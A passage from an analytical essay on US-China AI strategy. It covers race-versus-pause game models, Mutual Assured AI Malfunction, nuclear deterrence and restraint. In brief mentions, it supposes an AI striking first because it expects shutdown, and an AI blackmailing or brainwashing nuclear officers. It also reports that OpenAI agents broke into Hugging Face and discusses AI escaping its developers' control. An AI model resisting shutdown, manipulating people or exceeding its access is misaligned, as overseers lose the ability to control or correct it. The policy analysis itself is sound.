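*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, reaches a grimmer result. Cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but in Root's simplest model the two end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds makes the competition worse, whereas repetition can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Cooperation becomes a prospect only when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others, and even then he has in mind cooperation on non-proliferation.

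In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad losing control of AI would have to look before a moratorium served each state's own interest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe.

In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses moves more slowly but runs no such risk itself. A safe win is worth 1, and when the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe costs both countries C. For two equally capable countries that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

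| Cost of catastrophe (C) | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause (a trust dilemma) |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses even if the other races |

A state that thought defeat was as bad as extinction would set C at 0 and race. In the terms of the rough calculation, a C of 1.6 is a d of about 0.39, so a stable pause requires both countries to think that losing to the other would be less than about 39% as bad as extinction. If losing safely still brings some benefits, say 0.3 instead of 0, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

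A country in the lead is more willing to pause than the one behind it. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same pace. It would pause, even against a racing rival, once C passed about 1.4. The country behind would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while America complies, but they attribute this to the character of the Communist Party. In this model, any country far enough behind would be tempted to cheat.

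The moratorium looks better than it should because a country that pauses and still wins is assumed to get a perfectly safe superintelligence, even though a pause might not solve alignment. If racing carried a 2% risk instead of 15%, and gave a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 3.5.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. But most of their evidence, such as open letters, polls and new safety institutes, dates from 2023 and 2024, before the second Trump administration made "global AI dominance" its stated aim.

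### A third danger, and doubts about the race

Rendall and colleagues don't call themselves defensive realists, but much of their argument relies on the security dilemma. They warn that in a race the United States could be overtaken or could provoke a war, both familiar dangers from earlier arms races, and they add loss of control as a third.

These dangers make one another worse. A weaker nuclear power that feared a sudden attack might hand launch decisions to AI, much as the Soviet Union prepared its "dead hand" system to retaliate if its leaders were killed. A security dilemma could also arise between people and the AI. People might fear that it was about to take over, the AI might expect them to shut it down, and both might have reason to strike first even if they would rather cooperate.

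They also doubt that China is racing. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race comes "almost entirely" from people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in it. Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

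This evidence isn't conclusive, because a secret Chinese programme might look much the same from outside, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. But the evidence is still a good reason to put q, the chance that China builds if America holds back, well below 0.9. That estimate would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would race whatever it thought the other was doing. It matters a great deal in a trust dilemma, where an American government that wrongly assumed China was racing could start a race itself.

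Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with China, and to share what it learns. They recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons were secure, and it would likewise be safer if China could control its own AI.

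But better alignment methods would lower p and r, which can make racing more tempting in the rough calculation. Sharing them still looks right if the measure is the lives at stake, because a race between two countries that can probably control their AI is much less dangerous than one between two that can't.

### Kissinger, Allison and arms control

Classical realism is older than the theories of Waltz and Mearsheimer. It puts more weight on human nature and leaders' judgement than on the structure of the international system, and it values prudence. Scholars often place Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, in this tradition, although Niall Ferguson subtitled the first volume of his Kissinger biography *The Idealist*. In his 1957 book on nuclear weapons, Kissinger argued that the threat of all-out nuclear war was too catastrophic to be credible. He later negotiated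 arms limits with a Soviet government he did not trust.

Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison applied this experience to AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They called on the United States and China to work together to avert catastrophe. They feared that AI might erode nuclear deterrents or let small groups make viruses as deadly as a great power's weapons. They also asked whether machines with superhuman capabilities would threaten humanity's position as "master of the universe", which goes well beyond the usual realist concern with other states.

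*The Path to AI Arms Control* cites history as grounds for hope, noting that in 1945 nobody could conceive of the world going seven decades without using nuclear weapons again. A year later, Allison (2024) again cited nuclear weapons as the most recent analogous case, while acknowledging that nobody had confident answers about AI's risks. He has also written that the United States "can compete—and win". A classical realist sees no contradiction between this and seeking limits, since Kissinger competed and negotiated with the Soviet Union at the same time.

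However, The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while American export controls treated China as one of the places it mustn't spread to. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24* covered the essay and, in the same issue, reported that new American chip rules had closed a loophole that had let Nvidia sell $5 billion of chips to Chinese companies.

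The two governments have since agreed on very little. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI (*China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, 2026). The statement covers only that decision and places no limit on how capable AI may become. In June 2026, a month after a summit in Beijing, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement.

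Ferguson takes up Kissinger's proposal with more urgency. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and thinks China has rational grounds to fear an American cyberattack. China might respond by asserting control over Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made. He suggests it could begin without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist.

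He also thinks China has more reason to negotiate than the Soviet Union had. Soviet leaders put off talks until they had caught up in nuclear forces, whereas China needs an agreement now because it is behind and vulnerable. Dodge and Hochberg see the same gap as a reason for the United States to refuse. Ferguson answers that America is weaker than it thinks. It has run down its munitions in the war with Iran and spends more on interest than on defence, so it can't afford an uncontrolled arms race either.

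Ferguson proposes that the United States and China agree on a non-proliferation regime, using their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading. This could do a lot to stop terrorists and criminals from using AI to make weapons. But he also fears that humanity will build "an alien intelligence" that destroys it, and non-proliferation alone would not stop the two countries most likely to build one from doing so.

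## Deterrence: whether threats of sabotage or nuclear weapons can stop a dash for superintelligence

The United States and China might also restrain each other without an agreement, as nuclear powers have done for decades. Some strategists think either government could stop the other's dash for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. Others think both countries' nuclear weapons already protect them so well that neither has much to fear from losing the race.

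### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if a rival was turning its lead in AI into a decisive advantage, a great power would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and would carry out the threat if the project went ahead. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

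The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But under MAIM, a state would attack before its rival finished building superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The threatened attacks would escalate in steps. A government would begin with espionage, then covertly spoil a training run, then openly attack data centres, first with malicious software and later with missiles. As a last step, it would attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds some harsher possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high above the United States that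 would wreck electronics across the continent.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets for now. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most companies' security is lax, and the best chips come from fragile supply chains. If both sides expect an attempt at superintelligence to fail, neither has to trust the other's promises. In the rough calculation, the threat of force lowers q, the chance that the rival builds.

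MAIM works only if both countries stay vulnerable. Its proponents want governments to put data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people, and to avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a dash. This conflicts with the advice of Frelinger and Mueller, who want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. China may also be reluctant to accept MAIM, because *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay presenting it to general readers, lists maintaining "strategic advantage" among MAIM's purposes, alongside preventing escalation.

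The risk that a rival will lose control of its AI gives governments a second reason to attack, because losing control would endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. A recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and it would leave people little chance to check how the systems were changing.

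This puts the alignment problem inside a realist argument, although Hendrycks and Khoja don't use the realist label. They defend sabotage as a way to keep "some balance of power", which Waltz expected states to do. But sabotaging a rival doesn't reduce the risk that a country loses control of its own AI. A government that thought only Chinese superintelligence was dangerous could attack China's project and continue its own. MAIM restrains both countries only if both countries' projects are vulnerable to attack.

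### Visible progress and a known red line

A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows which actions would trigger it and expects the other side to detect them. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States or China could monitor the other well enough. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, which had needed much less hardware than its American competitors' models.

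Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake the stockpile for part of a superintelligence project and set off an attack. Analysts could also miss a real project until it was too late. If each government knows that the other might attack by mistake, each has a reason to attack early.

Even developers don't always know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it had their logs. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

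Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but think this is true of any race for superintelligence. They expect the threat of sabotage to help, because it gives each government a way to press the other for inspections. David Abecassis disagrees in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that the reasoning is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it can't see the violation without inspections. It could threaten something else its rival values, such as assets unrelated to AI, but states have good reason to resist blackmail.

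The red line is also hard to draw. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a country could approach such a line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI takes over a little more of the research each year, and no single step is as unmistakable as a missile launch.

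Abecassis adds that this line comes very late. Some researchers think a recursion could happen too fast for any response, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Developers also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. A country could therefore come close to the line without intending to.

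Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited, because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, but a recursion could begin inside a data centre without anyone outside knowing.

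Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can see both, and stopping a project there would leave a wide margin for error, though it would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. His institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike to enforce an international agreement. MAIM's proponents instead hope that threats made before an agreement exists can help produce one.

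### Whether an attack would work

Sabotage seems more likely to delay a project than to stop it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11% of the machines it could have hit, according to Abecassis. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and someone could turn off the power before it spread.

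Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players act out a race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt development, though he admits the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to rebuild, spread training across many sites or move underground.

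Delaney gives some reasons sabotage could do more. Compute is still highly concentrated, and hardening it takes time in which a rival could catch up. An attacker might also insert hidden code into an American model, or just claim that it had. If the United States then couldn't trust the model in its weapons, it would have trouble turning its lead into a military advantage.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, doubted that even a credible threat of attack would stop a country from pursuing superintelligence. If the country carries on and a rival destroys its programme, it ends up roughly where it would have been had it stopped, apart from the money it wasted. If the attack fails, it gets superintelligence. So a country that wants superintelligence has little reason to stop unless it would lose more than the programme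 in an attack.

Attacks on the rest of the country's economy or its armed forces could do more harm, but they would also make war more likely. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion. The argument assumes that superintelligence benefits the country that builds it. If its leaders think they will probably lose control, they already have reason not to build it, and a threatened attack may only confirm that decision.

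Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can help even when a rival is determined to race. The rival has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. It may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as a recursion. If it hardens its project and refuses every inspection, others learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race at all costs once it expected such a response.

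Much of this reply is about making the race slower and perhaps more careful, which is a more modest aim than preventing it. A delay could still be valuable if developers used it to work on alignment. But once a project was hidden, outsiders would have more trouble checking it for military plans or for signs that its developers were losing control.

### Whether leaders would risk the attack

The attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

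An addition to the rough calculation can illustrate their choice. Suppose the rival is about to succeed. Let s be the chance that an attack stops its project for good, w the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war, and n how bad that war would be compared with human extinction. Attacking is then roughly the smaller expected loss when

w × n < s × (r + (1 − r) × d)

Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of losing control (r = 0.2), a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction (n = 0.5), and the attack has a 50% chance of working (s = 0.5). A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction (d = 1) would attack even if war was almost certain. A government that thinks defeat is a tenth as bad (d = 0.1) would attack only if the chance of war was below 28%. If the attack had a 10% chance of working, the limit would fall to 20% for the first government and about 6% for the second.

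Covert attacks are less risky than open ones. Karl Mueller notes in the volume from Perry World House and RAND that some cost so little that poor odds of success wouldn't deter an attacker. The victim may also be unable to prove who was responsible, which makes retaliation harder. But the safest attacks for a government to make are probably also the least likely to stop a project permanently.

China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it needed and put the technology to better use. Wildeford and Delaney think theft could keep China close enough to prevent American domination. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments on their essay that theft is arguably a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and it would give a second country a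 system it might be unable to control.

Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it about 60% likely that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then about 60% likely that America would back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that all three hold. The figures are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that America would be less likely to back down if it behaved as offensive realism expects, because it would accept more risk of war for a decisive advantage.

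In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine why a state might attack, whether to keep AGI from a rival or to protect its own lead. They think such a war is much less likely than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) summarizes their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

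Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that leaders who don't understand what superintelligence could do may stumble into building it, but that advisers who explain it to them could make war more likely. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can't avoid this problem because it depends on leaders understanding the stakes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

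### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

In the same volume from Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon questions the fear that MAIM rests on, arguing that superintelligence would probably not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. AI could make a country richer and its army better, but that would only help it in the older kind of conflict.

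To change this, AI would have to find a way to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, or to stop nearly all of them after launch. In a first strike, the attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack. Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

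If an enemy has 200 weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each.

The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from enough sensors to find every weapon, especially if the defender uses decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. States could also hide weapons on the seabed or in an enemy's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

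A cyberattack might make the number of weapons matter less, because a single intrusion could disable many at once. Fearon proposes cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks much more thoroughly, and protecting the radio links they still need with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The effects of an attack on communications would also wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

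He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably and fly among decoys. Crews can program them before launch, so an enemy has no signals to hijack. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a country could smuggle in bombs as gangs smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near a port. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

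Hendrycks and Khoja think the speed at which AI scientists could invent new weapons matters more than any particular threat, such as AI exposing submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon can suggest countermeasures to each threat, but a country far behind might not build them in time.

Fearon replies that the attacker would be slow too. Even a brilliant design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. A country also doesn't have to match its rival's AI to use some of his countermeasures, such as isolating communications and dispersing weapons. His case therefore looks strong for the first years after a breakthrough, and weaker if one country keeps a large lead for decades.

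Even if deterrence survives, it could be more dangerous than it is today. Missiles that need no contact after launch are hard to call back, and unauthorized people could get hold of a bomb hidden in a foreign city. Fearon accepts that states might take such risks to restore their ability to retaliate.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of conventional war. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have left its army surrounded. A superintelligence might find the best gamble, but it could still lose. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. Despite its military strength, the United States couldn't impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger thinks even a country with a reliable nuclear monopoly might struggle to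 get its way in everyday disputes.

### How a secure deterrent changes the choice

If Fearon is right, losing the race would be much less dangerous, so d should fall. In the earlier example, the rival has a 50% chance of building superintelligence and, if it does, a 20% chance of losing control of it. If d falls from 1 to 0.1, the highest chance of losing control that a country should accept to build first falls from 50% to 14%. The country's own chance of losing control is 20%, so it should hold back.

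But a low d doesn't always settle the matter. If the rival has a 0.9 chance of building, the limit is about 25%, and the same country should still build first. Most of the danger it faces is then that the rival will lose control of its AI. Nuclear weapons are little help against that, because an AI that has escaped its makers has no cities that a nuclear strike could threaten. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might threaten global security on their own.

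The case for sabotage changes in a similar way. With d at 0.1, the expected loss from a rival about to succeed is 0.28, of which 0.2 comes from loss of control. A government that accepted Fearon's argument would have little reason to risk war merely to avoid domination. It might still attack for fear that the rival would lose control, but the rival's nuclear weapons would be as strong a reason not to as before.

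Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Mueller points out that a government could attack because it expected a rival to use AI to disarm it, even if no AI could. Weisiger thinks preventive wars over AGI are unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers share his doubts about its military value. Persuading them could calm the race, as long as they didn't also conclude that AI was too weak to escape its developer's control, which wouldn't require the ability to disarm China.

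## Restraint: less fear of China, and an unsettled view of AI itself

Advocates of restraint have relied on something like Fearon's argument for decades. They add that oceans separate the United States from every other great power and that its neighbours are weak. They conclude that few events abroad can endanger Americans at home, and that people in Washington often exaggerate the ones that might. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. In 2003, the Bush administration invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq didn't have.

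Restrainers also worry about rivalry's effects at home. Rivalry takes money from other uses, and a government that thinks it is in an emergency tends to be lenient with anyone who promises victory.

Restrainers feel secure, so they would set d low in the rough calculation. Those who think Washington exaggerates its rivals' ambitions would also set q low. Suppose China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if America holds back (q = 0.2) and a 20% chance of losing control of it (r = 0.2), and that a Chinese superintelligence under control would be a tenth as bad as extinction (d = 0.1). America should then build first only if its own chance of losing control is below about 6%. An offensive realist might accept a risk of almost 90%.

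But restraint, like offensive realism, doesn't supply a value for p. If p and r were both 2%, the limit would be about 2.4%, and building first would be slightly better. A restrainer therefore needs a view of AI as well as of China.

### Butter over guns

In their CSIS paper, Lonergan and Jensen call restraint "the logical grand strategy for the AI era." They write that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because American nuclear deterrence still works and Russia is in relative decline. They expect several centres of AI power in the coming decades.

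Rendall and colleagues are less comfortable with nuclear deterrence, which they think is nearly certain to fail in the long run. They think its success so far has made governments complacent, and they fear that early success in aligning AI could do the same.

Lonergan and Jensen expect AI to change economic power most of all, which suits a strategy that puts "butter" before "guns". They cite a 2023 McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Under that strategy, the United States should invest at home in data, compute, energy and supply chains. Abroad, it should replace some of its military alliances with looser economic partnerships that bring in the materials and money AI needs. Drones and software could take over from some soldiers and intelligence officers, allowing a smaller defence budget.

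Advocates of restraint would also be less punitive towards China, partly because America depends on it. China controls 98% of the supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90% of the world's rare earths. It recently restricted exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute, then backed down.

Lonergan and Jensen favour more permissive domestic regulation so that American technology companies can keep growing. They praise the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and still want the United States to try to lead the world in AI. Their version of restraint would make the contest with China less hostile but would not necessarily slow it down.

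Lonergan and Jensen base their case for permissive regulation on the priority they give to economic strength. Restraint's view of security, if anything, supports stricter rules. If a rival's gains matter only when they threaten the homeland, America can give up part of its lead to take precautions.

The rough calculation leaves that half out, because it gives a safe superintelligence a value of 0. Let b be what a safe superintelligence would add to the country's welfare, as a fraction of the loss from extinction. Building first is then better when

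p × (1 + b) < b + q × (r + (1 − r) × d)

If b is 0.1 and the restrainer's other numbers stay the same, the highest acceptable chance of losing control rises from about 6% to about 14%. A country with no fear of China could therefore still take a large risk because it expected to get rich. But b should include only the gains that superintelligence adds beyond those of ordinary AI, which the country could have anyway. The McKinsey estimate covers gains from generative AI, so it is a poor argument for building something far more dangerous.

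Lonergan and Jensen mention alignment only briefly. They note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks keeping AI aligned with human preferences matters more than mobilising resources for AI, and that Bostrom fears competition without global governance. They also cite Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who favours open research and decentralised development. They don't choose among the three views, and their recommendations seem to assume that companies can control what they build.

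They call the companies' power "as much a risk as an opportunity" and expect businesses to form coalitions that push for deregulation. Yet the permissive rules they recommend would give those coalitions much of what they want.

### What restraint organisations have published

Lonergan and Jensen also say that much of the writing on restraint has not explicitly connected it to AI. Two examples from restraint organisations are consistent with this, although neither is enough to show what its publisher thinks about superintelligence.

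Defense Priorities is a Washington group whose stated mission is a "realistic grand strategy prioritizing restraint". In a comment posted by the group, *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024), its director of military analysis, Jennifer Kavanagh, judged that new American chip controls were aimed at AI that could speed up China's battlefield decisions or weapons development. She thought the controls wouldn't stop anything due by 2027, when American intelligence agencies believe Xi wants his forces ready for an operation against Taiwan, and that the main target was probably what China might have by 2035. Kavanagh treats AI here as a tool that armies use, and doesn't discuss the possibility that an army might lose control of it or the influence of Silicon Valley.

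The Quincy Institute also promotes restraint. Its paper *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) describes how both countries have moved from scientific globalism to scientific nationalism. It sets out a "smart openness" model meant to manage competition while preserving innovation. The paper is about science in general, but the model has an obvious use in AI safety, where each country gains if the other's researchers learn how to keep AI under control.

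The Carnegie Endowment's American Statecraft Program doesn't use the restraint label, but it wants a more disciplined foreign policy that recognises the limits of American power. Its writers have taken up AI more directly. Christopher Chivvis, who hosts its podcast, accepted in a conversation with the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl that staying ahead of China in AI would help the United States, then asked how far the country should go to do so (Chivvis and Kahl (2025), in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). After Trump hosted Xi in September 2026, Prescott (2026) warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, also written for the programme, that people might remember the meeting as a "fatal blunder", and blamed Washington, Beijing and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action.

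If the race with China is partly exaggerated, Prescott's complaint that leaders fear AI too little fits well with restrainers' usual complaint that leaders fear foreign countries too much.

### Who benefits from the race

There is evidence that the people who talk most about an AI race with China have exaggerated it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have invoked China to seek money, contracts and lighter regulation. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

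Opponents of safety rules have used the argument too. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models before release. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

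Politicians from both parties took up the theme. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked rivalry between countries, and that several senators then made the same link between unhindered AI and American values. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

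This shows that American officials have heard a good deal about China from people with a financial interest in what those officials conclude. The race may still be real, because a company can also profit from a true claim.

### How hard China is racing

The better evidence comes from China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. The government wanted AI to raise productivity and help the economy move away from cheap exports, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China as the excuse.

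Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't moved to pool the country's compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require.

China also spends much less than the United States. Alibaba announced $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the four largest American cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 at $650 billion.

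Much of this case comes from a small group of researchers, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Transformer's own editor and others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also quotes an earlier judgement by Ó hÉigeartaigh that the race began as a fiction and largely remains one. Chinese budgets and plans are public, though, so critics can check them.

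Some evidence points the other way. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, though he also warned of "unprecedented risks". By November 2026, Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If he is right, they could still start an intelligence explosion by accident.

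China's low spending may also reflect what it can afford more than what it wants. Brookings attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to American export controls and limited capital. The laboratories might race harder if they had more chips.

Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden and isn't a restrainer, gives other reasons for concern. In late 2025 he put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, down from one or two years not long before. He said China had also planted malware in American infrastructure, probably to cut power in a war, and was quickly expanding its nuclear forces. But he warned that a policy aimed at the Communist Party's collapse could end in a catastrophic conflict, and said a "race to the bottom" in AI should be avoided.

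A restrainer can accept Kahl's facts and still keep d fairly low. More Chinese warheads don't remove America's ability to retaliate. The malware is a stronger objection, because oceans don't protect against it and better AI would make such attacks easier. A country could therefore suffer serious harm from a rival's AI without facing conquest.

The evidence on q is harder to interpret because q depends on what China would do *if America held back*. China has kept close partly by following American companies, and if they stopped, it would have no one to follow, which should lower q. But China would also have more time, and it could keep improving its models for ordinary commercial reasons until one became much more capable than anyone had planned. The finding that Beijing isn't seeking superintelligence makes a deliberate dash for it less likely, but does little to rule out this slower route.

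### What racing might provoke

Paul Triolo, an analyst of China's technology industry, also thinks the race has become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that American officials adopted the idea of a decisive advantage without thinking through how China would respond. Like Katzke and Futerman, he fears attacks on data centres. He also thinks that if Beijing believed American companies were about to succeed with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have.

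Triolo blames Washington's approach for disrupting the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and for blocking an international regime for AI safety that couldn't work without China. He doesn't claim the restraint label, but his method is a restrainer's: he counts the costs of a policy against a threat he thinks its supporters never examined properly. He finds no evidence, for example, that Chinese firms linked to the military would run sensitive work on foreign cloud services, one of the fears used to justify controls. (His confidence that "no government would allow this" is not evidence either.)

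Triolo takes the danger from AI itself seriously. He wants direct talks between the United States and China on AGI, a revival of the international process that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and Chinese companies included in the industry's safety forum.

His proposal that companies publish their models' weights is more doubtful. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Publishing them would make AI projects more transparent, which might calm a rival. But nobody can recall the weights once they are public, so if a model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could not shut down every copy. The proposal could therefore reduce fear between states while increasing the risk of losing control of AI.

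### "America First" arguments for a deal

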